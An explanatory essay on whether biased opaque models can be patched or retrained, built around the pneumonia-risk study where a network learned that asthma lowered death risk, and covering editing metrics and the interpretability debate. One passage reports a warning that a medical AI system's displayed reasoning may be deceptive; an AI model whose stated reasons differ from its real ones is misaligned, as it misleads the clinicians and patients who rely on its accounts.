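# Whether opaque models can be incrementally corrected

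## What it means to correct an opaque model piece by piece

A machine-learning model is a computer program containing numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit past cases. Many accurate models are opaque, meaning people cannot predict or check their behaviour by reading them. When an opaque model turns out to be biased, its owner can patch the fault, retrain the model or stop using it. Researchers disagree about which is right for high-stakes decisions, those that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or rights. Most of the points in dispute had already come up in a mid-1990s study of pneumonia patients.

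### The pneumonia network

Pneumonia put about 900,000 Americans in hospital each year at the time, and many of them would have recovered at home. Researchers on a project in Pittsburgh wanted a model that would estimate a patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell built a neural network for this task in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, and other members of the project trained rival models on data from the same patients.

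The network predicted best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that it had an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features of a patient. The curve plots the share of bad outcomes a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for "high risk" moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The network therefore ranked about 86 in 100 such pairs correctly, and logistic regression about 77.

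That gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by giving up the network. The two figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the models had to predict death, certain emergency admissions to intensive care or a severe complication, rather than death alone. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. A rule-based model scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. On a larger dataset of 14,199 hospital patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on those patients and found that all their error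 rates were within one percentage point of each other.

The rule-based model exposed the problem. Doctors could read its if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 with blood oxygen above a certain level is at low risk. On one of the datasets, the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking this rule to the project's doctors. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice trouble with their breathing early and go to a doctor sooner, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they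 died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The records were accurate, but a model that followed them would have been dangerous. Its purpose was to decide who needed hospital care, and patients with asthma looked safe only because they had received that care. The 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues states the project's central assumption, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This does not hold for patients with asthma. The project could not have collected better data, because randomly assigning severely ill people to home treatment would be unethical. The usual check on a model, its accuracy on a holdout set (labelled cases that the developers keep out of training and use only for testing), could not reveal the fault either. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so scoring them as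 low risk raised the model's measured accuracy.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the team knew of at least three ways to repair the network: retrain it without asthmatics, remove asthma from the inputs, or relabel every asthmatic in the data as a death. None of these is very good. Without data on asthmatics, or without asthma as an input, the network would at best assign asthmatics the same risk as other patients with similar findings, when the doctors put their risk well above that. Relabelling treats the care that patients received as if it were death. Still, the team believed that it could solve the asthma problem. It rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and its predictions would then have supported sending them home.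 There was no evidence of such a fault, but nobody could rule it out by reading the network.

The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could find and change to zero or a positive number.

The team only inferred that the network had the fault. Because the cruder rule-based model had learned the pattern, they took it as certain that the network had as well. Their fear of further faults was conjecture when they acted on it, but a readable model of the same data later supported it by showing similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

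### Repairing a fault and trusting the model

The episode raises two questions that people often confuse, namely whether the owner of an opaque model can repair a known fault and whether anyone has good reason to rely on the model after the repair. Caruana (2017) distinguishes them in the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, noting that even if the asthma problem could be removed from the network, other bad patterns might remain that the rule-based model had missed.

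Experiments can settle whether a particular fault has been repaired, by applying the correction to the faulty cases and checking the results. Whether to trust the model is harder to settle, because that depends on faults for which there are no cases yet. Testers can probe an opaque model from outside, for instance by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two risks, but somebody has to think of asthma first. One can therefore accept that a model's faults can be repaired and still not trust it, as the pneumonia team did. A model might also have one fault that resists correction and still be reliable for a use in which that fault never matters.

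Whether a model needs correcting also depends on the decision it will serve. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern would not be a fault for an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under normal care, and that removing it would make the insurer's forecasts less accurate.

### Terms

In the 1997 version of the pneumonia network, 63 inputs (age, blood pressure, asthma and so on) fed eight intermediate units, which fed one output, the risk of death. Each unit multiplied the numbers it received by weights, added them up and passed the sum through a smooth curve. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. This network had about 600 of them. Activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they change from patient to patient while the weights stay the same.

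A model can be opaque even when all its weights are public. A person could print the network's 600 weights on a sheet of paper and still not see how it treats asthma, because the effect of that input runs through eight units at once and depends on the other 62 inputs. Cooper and colleagues described this weakness of neural networks in 1997, noting that it is hard to see what a trained network has learned and to add medical knowledge that the data lack. Today's language models have billions of weights. In a readable model, such as a points score or the project's logistic regression, a person can inspect and change every term.

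The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a systematic difference in a model's errors or decisions between groups of people, as when a model underestimates the risk for asthmatics but is accurate for other patients. It can also mean that a model relies on a feature it should not use, as when a model for screening job applicants marks people down for being women. Fixing one kind of bias can leave the other in place. For example, a model that ignores gender may still make more errors about women.

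Retraining means fitting the model again with changed data, changed labels or a different emphasis on some examples. A patch is a targeted change that corrects one identified fault without training the model again on its full data. The three repairs that the pneumonia team considered for its network were all retraining, while changing the asthma weight in the logistic regression was a patch. Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished model on a smaller dataset, falls between the two. It counts as a patch when developers use it to correct one fault. Much fine-tuning has a different purpose, such as preparing a general model for a new task, and then it counts as a later change to a patched model.

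### Where a patch can go

An owner can attach a correction at four points, which differ in how far they reach into the model.

- Instructions. A language model takes text as input, so its owner can put a standing request in front of whatever the user writes, such as a request for fair and unbiased answers. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, replace the words with a short string of trained numbers that goes in the same place; for a model with seven billion weights it adds 0.003 percent to the total, and the weights themselves do not change.
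- Outputs. The owner lets the model compute its answer and then alters the answer by a separate rule. A hospital could have raised the network's risk score for every asthmatic by a fixed amount, or admitted asthmatics whatever the score.
- Weights. An editing method works out which weights to change in order to correct a particular response, and overwrites them. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, describe this as a way to update facts in a language model with little data and computing power.
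- Activations. Here a small program intervenes while the model is processing an input. Typically it removes the part of the activations that lies along a concept direction, meaning a direction along which inputs differ when a concept such as gender differs.

### Four tests of a patch

Research on editing facts in language models has produced a fairly settled set of measures, which also apply to correcting bias. None of them can be used until someone has found the fault.

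The patch has to fix the cases that people reported. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the standard name for this, reliability, which means that after an edit, the model gives the new answer to the question that the edit was about. A reliable patch to the pneumonia network would make it classify the asthmatics in the records as high-risk.

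A correction also has to cover related cases. If an editor updates a model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model should also give the new name when someone asks who currently leads the country. Researchers call this generality. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also measures portability, which covers questions that are connected to the edited fact but don't restate it. In a hospital, the related case might be a patient who wheezes but whose record leaves the asthma box empty. A patch that works only when the box is ticked has fixed little beyond the reported error.

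A patch should leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone, and the name for this is locality. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on an editing method, measures it by running the model before and after the edit on unrelated prompts:

locality = (number of predictions that stay the same) / (number of predictions compared)

This formula compares the patched model with the old model, not with the truth. If the pneumonia network had underestimated the risk to pregnant women, a patch for asthma that preserved that error exactly would have received a perfect score. High locality shows that a patch did no new damage, but it gives no reason to think that the model was sound to begin with. *KLOD* also treats the measures as competing aims. The more broadly a correction applies in order to cover every asthmatic, the more likely it is to change the scores of similar patients who don't have asthma.

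Finally, the patch has to last. Owners go on changing their models, by adding more patches or by fine-tuning them for new work, and either can undo an earlier correction. Cheng and colleagues measure the damage from fine-tuning with what they call the edit flip ratio:

edit flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that worked before it)

The test is demanding. In one experiment, 93 percent of a thousand edits to the language model Llama 2 worked at first, but the success rate fell to 50 percent after routine fine-tuning on unrelated material. Other combinations of model and method lost much less, and a few lost nothing. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why edits are fragile. A model acquires its original knowledge from many differently worded texts and probably stores it across many layers,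 whereas an edit often relies on a single wording and changes only a few layers. If that is right, the original fault may last longer than the edit that covers it, and an owner who adapts a corrected model to a new hospital or task has to run the other three tests again.

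## The case for repairing opaque models and using them

The pneumonia team gave up its most accurate model because of faults it could only suspect. Others would correct such a model and use it. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people of this view "bias-fixers", as opposed to the "bias-blockers" who would keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions altogether. It described the fixers' position as still the orthodox one. The fixers mainly argue that software is easier to correct than the people who would otherwise make the decision, and that good test results can justify relying on a model that nobody understands.

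### Correcting software and correcting people

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, bases the first argument on two of his own studies. In the earlier one, he and fellow economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, a random half of which had distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names brought 50 percent more calls for interview. The researchers spent months on this before they had any data, and they learned only that employers discriminated on average, not which ones did. The later study examined a widely used algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed because it predicted their costs. The researchers only had to compare its scores for Black and white patients who were equally ill. Mullainathan likens this to asking the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times what it would do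 with a patient.

The argument rests on three claims, all of them empirical:

- Discrimination is easier to find in a model than in people.
- It is also easier to remove. Training people to notice their implicit biases has a modest effect at best, whereas Mullainathan's team and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would correct the health algorithm.
- A correction to software spreads. Every hospital that installs the new version gets it, while somebody has to persuade each manager separately.

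*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2019) develops the claim about finding discrimination. It accepts that nobody can tell what such an algorithm will do by reading its code. But anyone with access can run it, change one fact about a candidate, such as whether the candidate has a high-school diploma, and run it again. By contrast, a hiring manager cannot reliably say what he would have done with a slightly different applicant.

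They also distinguish two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The screener gives each candidate a score. The trainer is the procedure that builds the screener from past cases, and people decide what outcome it should predict, which inputs it may use and which cases it learns from. The trainer then produces the screener mechanically, so Kleinberg and colleagues think an auditor can trace any discrimination in the scores to one of those decisions. An auditor with the same data can also repeat the training. If the new version predicts much better, the original builder was careless or was hiding something.

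This analysis fits the pneumonia network, whose fault came from the outcome people chose for it to predict. The team already knew that its data came from treated patients, but it needed the rule about asthma to see which patients this would harm.

Queries can also miss bias. Changing a candidate's recorded race and running the model again shows only whether the model uses that entry. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a model with no access to race can rely on something correlated with it, such as neighbourhood or high school, and then the query would find nothing. Comparing equally ill patients of different races catches such proxies, but it requires a measure of illness without the same bias as the model, and sometimes no such measure exists. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. The firm's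 records will understate how well women with a given résumé would do, so testing the model against those records will not reveal that it underrates women.

Both works also make the argument conditional on regulation. Mullainathan wants companies to store the data behind their models and a well-funded agency to audit them, and wrote in 2019 that such regulation did not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues think that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their method also requires auditors to inspect a fixed model and fixed data, so it can't be used on systems that retrain constantly.

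The evidence that repair is easy is weaker than the evidence about detection. The health algorithm is a single case, and Mullainathan's team offered to help health systems build a new algorithm, which means retraining rather than patching. Owners of hiring software can also improve the figure that critics watch and still choose badly. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who led an examination of public material from 19 vendors, told Fortune (2019) that the vendors would point to rising diversity among their customers' hires, but that recommending more people did not guarantee recommending the right ones.

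Faults spread just as corrections do. The health algorithm had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Biased managers vary, so an applicant rejected by one may impress another, but if every employer uses the same model, they will all reject the same applicant. The total harm grows with the number of people the model scores each month and the number of months before somebody finds the fault, and easy repair only limits the harm after that.

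Sending out a corrected version has costs of its own. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot tell whether the model has improved or got worse. Hatherley calls this "update opacity", and cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which teams of a person and a model did markedly worse after an update, because users had learned when to rely on the old version and had to learn again. Bansal and colleagues proposed a score that developers could keep high to soften the effect:

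compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Compatibility has an advantage over locality as a measure of repairs. A patch scores higher on locality if it preserves the old model's errors. Those errors don't count toward compatibility, so an owner can correct as many as possible without lowering the score.

Even if all three claims hold, they only favour models over people. A points score is also software, and its owner can query it, change it and send out the new version just as easily. An owner needs another reason to prefer an opaque model to a readable one, usually accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in New York, where an algorithm's rankings could in principle have allowed courts to jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. This is a large improvement over judges' decisions, but the figure does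 not show how much of it a simpler model would have achieved.

### Trusting a model because it has passed its tests

The second argument starts from medicine, which already uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although nobody is sure why it works. Some treatments with a convincing rationale, by contrast, have done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. Another trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and researchers stopped it early because those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died more often.

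Some medical ethicists conclude that careful testing is a better reason to trust a model than an explanation of how it works. They make the empirical assumptions that medical theory is often too incomplete to guide decisions, that testing can establish a model's accuracy without any knowledge of its workings, and that the opaque model is more accurate than the alternatives. They also make the value judgement that a missed diagnosis is worse for patients than an unexplained one. Whether the opaque model is more accurate needs to be checked in each case, because its advantage can be small, as it was for the pneumonia network on the larger dataset.

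On this view, the pneumonia team misjudged what its data could support. All the patients in the records had received some care, so the records cannot show which patients, asthmatic or not, would be safe at home. Changing the asthma weight in a readable model would therefore have corrected one visible error and left the other scores just as unsuited to the decision. The ethicists propose specifying what a model is for, as regulators do with a drug, and testing it only for that use. This is a good objection to how the project used its data, although a readable model revealed the problem.

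The strength of the comparison with drugs depends on how a model is tested. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and see whether they do better than the rest. A test on a holdout set only compares predictions with records, so it could not reveal the asthma fault. The ethicists accept this and ask for trials that compare the model with standard care and measure patients' health. The precedent of aspirin and lithium therefore supports models that have been through such trials, and there are far fewer of these than models that score well on stored data.

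The people in a drug trial may also resemble the drug's later users more closely than a model's test cases resemble its later ones. A drug acts on bodies, which work in much the same way from one hospital to the next, but a model depends on records, which can change. Hatherley's examples include a hospital replacing its software, wealthier people moving into the district, and a celebrity's diagnosis sending many more people to the doctor. Durán and Jongsma, who defend opaque models in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), concede that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. This difference between drugs and models is one of degree, because doctors also give drugs to patients unlike those in the trials. Local testing can show how large the difference is for a particular model.

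Another difference matters more for repair. A drug remains the same molecule after its trial, but a patched model is a new model, so the old test results do not automatically apply to it. An owner who relies on testing has to test again after each correction, or show that the correction left the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The two arguments for opaque models, that they can be tested and that software is easy to change, are therefore in some tension, because the more an owner changes a model, the less useful its past test results become.

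### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma develop the argument from testing into a theory of when a person may believe a model's output. Their theory, computational reliabilism, extends an older philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight. In the version in *Beyond transparency* (2025), a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.

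Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to calculate doses of chemotherapy. According to the theory, the staff may trust the next dose because the system is reliable, even if they don't know how it calculated the dose. Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether a result is an artefact of how the model was built, the system's track record, and expert judgement.

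Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency could serve the same purpose. Owners often explain an opaque model with a second program that shows which inputs mattered, but users then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a strong objection to such explanations, but it does not apply to readable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency among the things that can support a judgement of reliability.

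Under this theory, a model needs more than high accuracy to count as reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses a neural network that supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. Durán denies that it was reliable. Its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test data, and it had no basis in a theory of what leads people to crime.

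Rare errors are a harder problem. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one grave mistake can be reason enough to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán answers that such mistakes reveal a gap in the evidence for reliability, and that the right response is often to narrow the claim. For example, a face-recognition system may be reliable for uncovered faces but not for people in masks. In another of his cases, a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán says that a check on who was taking each drug would have prevented this. It would have, but nobody had anticipated the problem with pet prescriptions. His theory is much more helpful for explaining why trust was misplaced than for deciding in advance whether the evidence is complete.

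Bias raises a similar difficulty. Suppose doctors diagnose 90 percent of patients correctly, with or without asthma, while a model is right for 95 percent of patients without asthma and 70 percent of those with it. If one patient in ten has asthma, the model is right for 92.5 percent overall, so it is more reliable than the doctors for the hospital as a whole but much less reliable for asthmatics. Hatherley points out that a model and a doctor can be compared across a whole population, a local community, a protected group or the patients with one disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. The theory favours deferring to the more reliable of the two when they disagree, but this advice is ambiguous when different comparisons give different answers.

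Recent work broadens what the tests have to cover. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that assessing the reliability of a computer-based judgement requires considering the people who use the system and the ethical stakes. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as one sign of reliability. Broader testing seems right, given what Bansal and colleagues found about updates, but it is more expensive. A hospital would have to test its own doctors working with the model, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

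Even when doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's result, they must still decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and Durán and Jongsma want doctors to make the decision. Prince and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* that opaque AI must be accurate and reliable, but that its use will probably need further reasons specific to the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a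 compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

Critics think this still gives up too much. According to *Critical Engagement* (2025), doctors who can see how a model reached its recommendation can judge whether to change their own minds, and they become better doctors in the process. A reliability figure doesn't help them learn in this way. *Response*, a 2026 reply to Durán and Jongsma in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that they conflate distinct technical concepts and ignore the methods established in fields where failures are dangerous.

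### Whether machines face a double standard

Defenders of opaque models also argue that models should not be held to a higher standard than judges. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people are often wrong about why they decided as they did, and that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. People normally expect an official to give a short account of the factors that counted most, and software can provide something similar for an opaque model. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that driving less at night would have lowered their premium.

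Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If it is, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore that concern is mistaken.

Step 1 is an empirical claim. Hill objects to step 2, a claim about standards, which does look doubtful. If judges and models are both too opaque, the comparison doesn't make either acceptable. People also tolerate opaque judges partly because no other kind can be appointed, whereas the owner of an opaque model can often get a readable model instead.

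There may be good reasons to treat algorithms and human decision makers differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Hatherley notes that a human expert who changes her mind can answer questions about it, and that a model can influence millions of decisions at once. Zerilli and colleagues had already answered the point about scale. They argue that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever decides. That is reasonable, but it means that a model that scores millions of people needs the strictest scrutiny.

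Zerilli and colleagues would allow a stricter standard for machines if machines could do much better than people. They did not think this applied to transparency, since they knew of nobody in explainable AI who claimed that algorithms had more potential for it than people. Kleinberg and colleagues do make that claim about screening algorithms, arguing that an auditor can rerun a model on altered cases but cannot do the same with a manager. If they are right, it is fair to ask more of the model. The argument that software is easy to examine and correct therefore weakens the complaint that models are held to a double standard.

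Language models complicate the comparison because they can write out reasons much as people do. BMJ's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) reports that reviewers who did not know who had written each treatment plan preferred the one by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, in 42 percent of cases and the doctor's in 8 percent. The post also warns that the reasoning such a system displays may be deceptive. A judge's stated reasons can likewise differ from the real ones. An owner should therefore check a patch by rerunning the faulty cases, not by relying on the model's own account.

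## The case for keeping opaque models out of high-stakes decisions

A language model's stated reasons may differ from its real ones, and outsiders' explanations of an opaque model can be wrong too. The best-known case against opaque models is based on this second problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that owners should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

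Rudin's term "black box" covers both models that are too complicated to follow and models that their owners keep secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it by hand, and she thinks people could understand it if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about complexity.

### Explanations and data errors

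Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates an opaque model. If the explanation matched the original in every case, it could replace the original. If the original is still needed, the explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which.

This objection applies to imitations of a whole model. A statement about one decision can be exactly true, for instance that an applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people combine a score with facts the model never received. For example, the COMPAS score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see this may not know that the score needs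 adjusting.

Even an explanation that nearly always agrees with the original model may compute its answers differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which could explain the finding. If so, an owner who believed ProPublica's explanation would try to remove a dependence that did not exist, and the scores would not change. They could still be biased in the sense of having more errors for one group than for another.

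Opacity also hides mistakes in what people type into a model. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, then:

share of forms with at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

With three entries, the share would be about 3 percent. Many mistakes will not change the decision, but Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. This is partly an argument for short models, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have just as many wrong entries. But a defendant could recompute a readable score and find the mistake. Patching the model would not help, because the mistake is in the data entered.

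### Accuracy and Rudin's two rules

These drawbacks might be worth accepting if opaque models were much more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it did about as well as COMPAS. COMPAS did not come from a learning algorithm, so this result is weak evidence of how the rules would compare with the best opaque model.

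Rudin's work on New York's power grid supports the claim better. Her team used old cable records and barely legible repair tickets to predict failures. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But engineers could read the simple models, and their comments led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions. These changes improved the predictions considerably, which a comparison on a fixed dataset would not show.

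Rudin proposes two rules, using "interpretable" to mean readable. The strict rule, which would apply only to some high-stakes decisions, is that "no black box should be deployed when there exists an interpretable model" that performs equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

Both rules would still allow some opaque models. Under the strict one, a company could sell an opaque model if no readable model performed as well, and Rudin wants the company to be responsible for finding out whether one does. She concedes that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help. The weaker rule would at least make companies try readable methods and let buyers judge whether the extra accuracy justifies using an opaque model.

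In the pneumonia case, the strict rule, read literally, would have allowed hospitals to use the network, because it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression even on the larger dataset. Correcting the asthma weight in the logistic regression would have widened the network's lead, because the corrected model would have matched the records less closely. A rule based on accuracy on stored data can therefore lead hospitals to choose an uncorrected opaque model over a corrected readable one.

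### Why an accurate readable model may exist

The strict rule applies only where an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin expects one in many cases because very different models can fit many datasets about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, put this into mathematical form. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a tolerance θ of the lowest:

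Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ }

If L is the share of wrong answers and θ is 0.01, these are the models within one percentage point of the best. When F is finite, the Rashomon ratio is the share of its models that are this good:

Rashomon ratio = (number of models in the Rashomon set) / (number of models in F)

The simplest version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1 percent of them are nearly as good as the best. Then 526 simple models are enough to be at least 99 percent sure that at least one of them is good. If 5 percent of the complex models are good, 104 simple models are enough, and if only 0.1 percent are good, 5,156 are needed. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial because nobody chooses simple models at random. The simple models could all lie in a part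 of the larger class where no model is good.

Their main theorem replaces the random sample with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within a small distance δ, and a small change to a model must cause only a small change in its error. If the Rashomon set can hold several separate balls of models with radius δ, each ball contains a different simple model, so there are at least as many simple models nearly as accurate as the best as there are balls that fit.

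Semenova and colleagues admit that most of the conditions are hard to verify on real data. They suggest an easy indirect test, which is to run several different algorithms on the data. If all of them do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and it is worth searching for a readable model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why these sets are often large. The cause they propose is noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Their explanation has four steps:

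1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable.
2. Models then do worse on new data than on the data used to train them.
3. Analysts notice this in testing and choose a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

A short calculation illustrates the first step. If a model is wrong on a share e of cases and noise flips a share r of the labels, its apparent error rate is e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r. With e = 0.10 and r = 0.20, the apparent rate is 0.26. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome with error rate p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19, and measuring the error rate equally precisely takes more data. The same noise would shrink a two-point difference between two models' error rates to 1.2 points, which makes the better model harder to identify.

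Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They prove the last step for decision trees, under further assumptions, and support it with experiments on 19 datasets. The third step is a claim about what careful analysts do.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restricts the argument to noisy problems, where the outcome depends partly on chance. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not such a problem, and she grants that neural networks dominate vision and language. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

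The argument shows at most that a good simple model exists. Finding it may take a lot of computation, and *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that current methods for listing all the good rule-based models scale poorly as the number of candidate rules grows. The simple model may also be biased, because a model belongs to the Rashomon set based only on how well it fits the records. The pneumonia project's logistic regression, for example, had learned the asthma pattern too.

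### The argument from undiscovered faults

Caruana's argument does not depend on the two kinds of model being equally accurate. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he said that every model ever trained on medical data had learned half a dozen things that were wrong. He meant patterns that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose, such as a low predicted risk for a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway. This is a judgement from experience rather than a count, but the pneumonia case suggests a general argument for it:

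1. The asthma fault arose because doctors gave more care to patients they thought were in danger.
2. Doctors do the same for other dangerous conditions, so the records probably contain other patterns of this kind.
3. An accurate model learns patterns that improve its predictions, including these.
4. Test cases from the same hospitals contain the same patterns, so the model passes its tests.

Finding one fault is therefore evidence of others.

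Even if a patch permanently made the network treat every asthmatic correctly, without affecting anyone else, every fault that concerns other patients would remain. The first fault gave the hospital reason to worry about its data, and the patch would not make that worry any less justified.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has records covering 20 conditions and thinks there is an even chance that past treatment has badly distorted them. Each condition has a 20 percent chance of causing a fault in the model if the records are badly distorted, and a 1 percent chance if they are not. The hospital should expect about 2.0 faults among the 19 conditions other than asthma. It checks asthma first and finds a fault. The probability of bad distortion rises from 50 percent to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 percent, and the expected number of faults among the other 19 conditions rises to about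 3.6. A perfect patch for asthma leaves that number unchanged.

How strongly one error suggests others depends on its cause. A clerk who once entered blood pressures in the wrong units gives little reason to suspect the asthma records. Treatment policies and gaps in the data affect the records of many conditions. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and Caruana, 2023) used readable models to detect the risks that arise when software fills in missing entries with estimates. An owner who identifies a shared cause can sometimes correct all its effects together by retraining. For example, the owner of the health algorithm that predicted costs could retrain it to predict illness instead. But retraining cannot supply outcomes that nobody recorded. Caruana describes a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, so no model of its records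 can learn how those patients would do without it.

Rudin makes a stronger claim than this argument supports. In an interview with Gulan (2026), she said that nobody can properly detect bias unless the model is interpretable. But Mullainathan's team detected bias in the health algorithm from the outside. An interpretable model can still reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

### Images, text and long models

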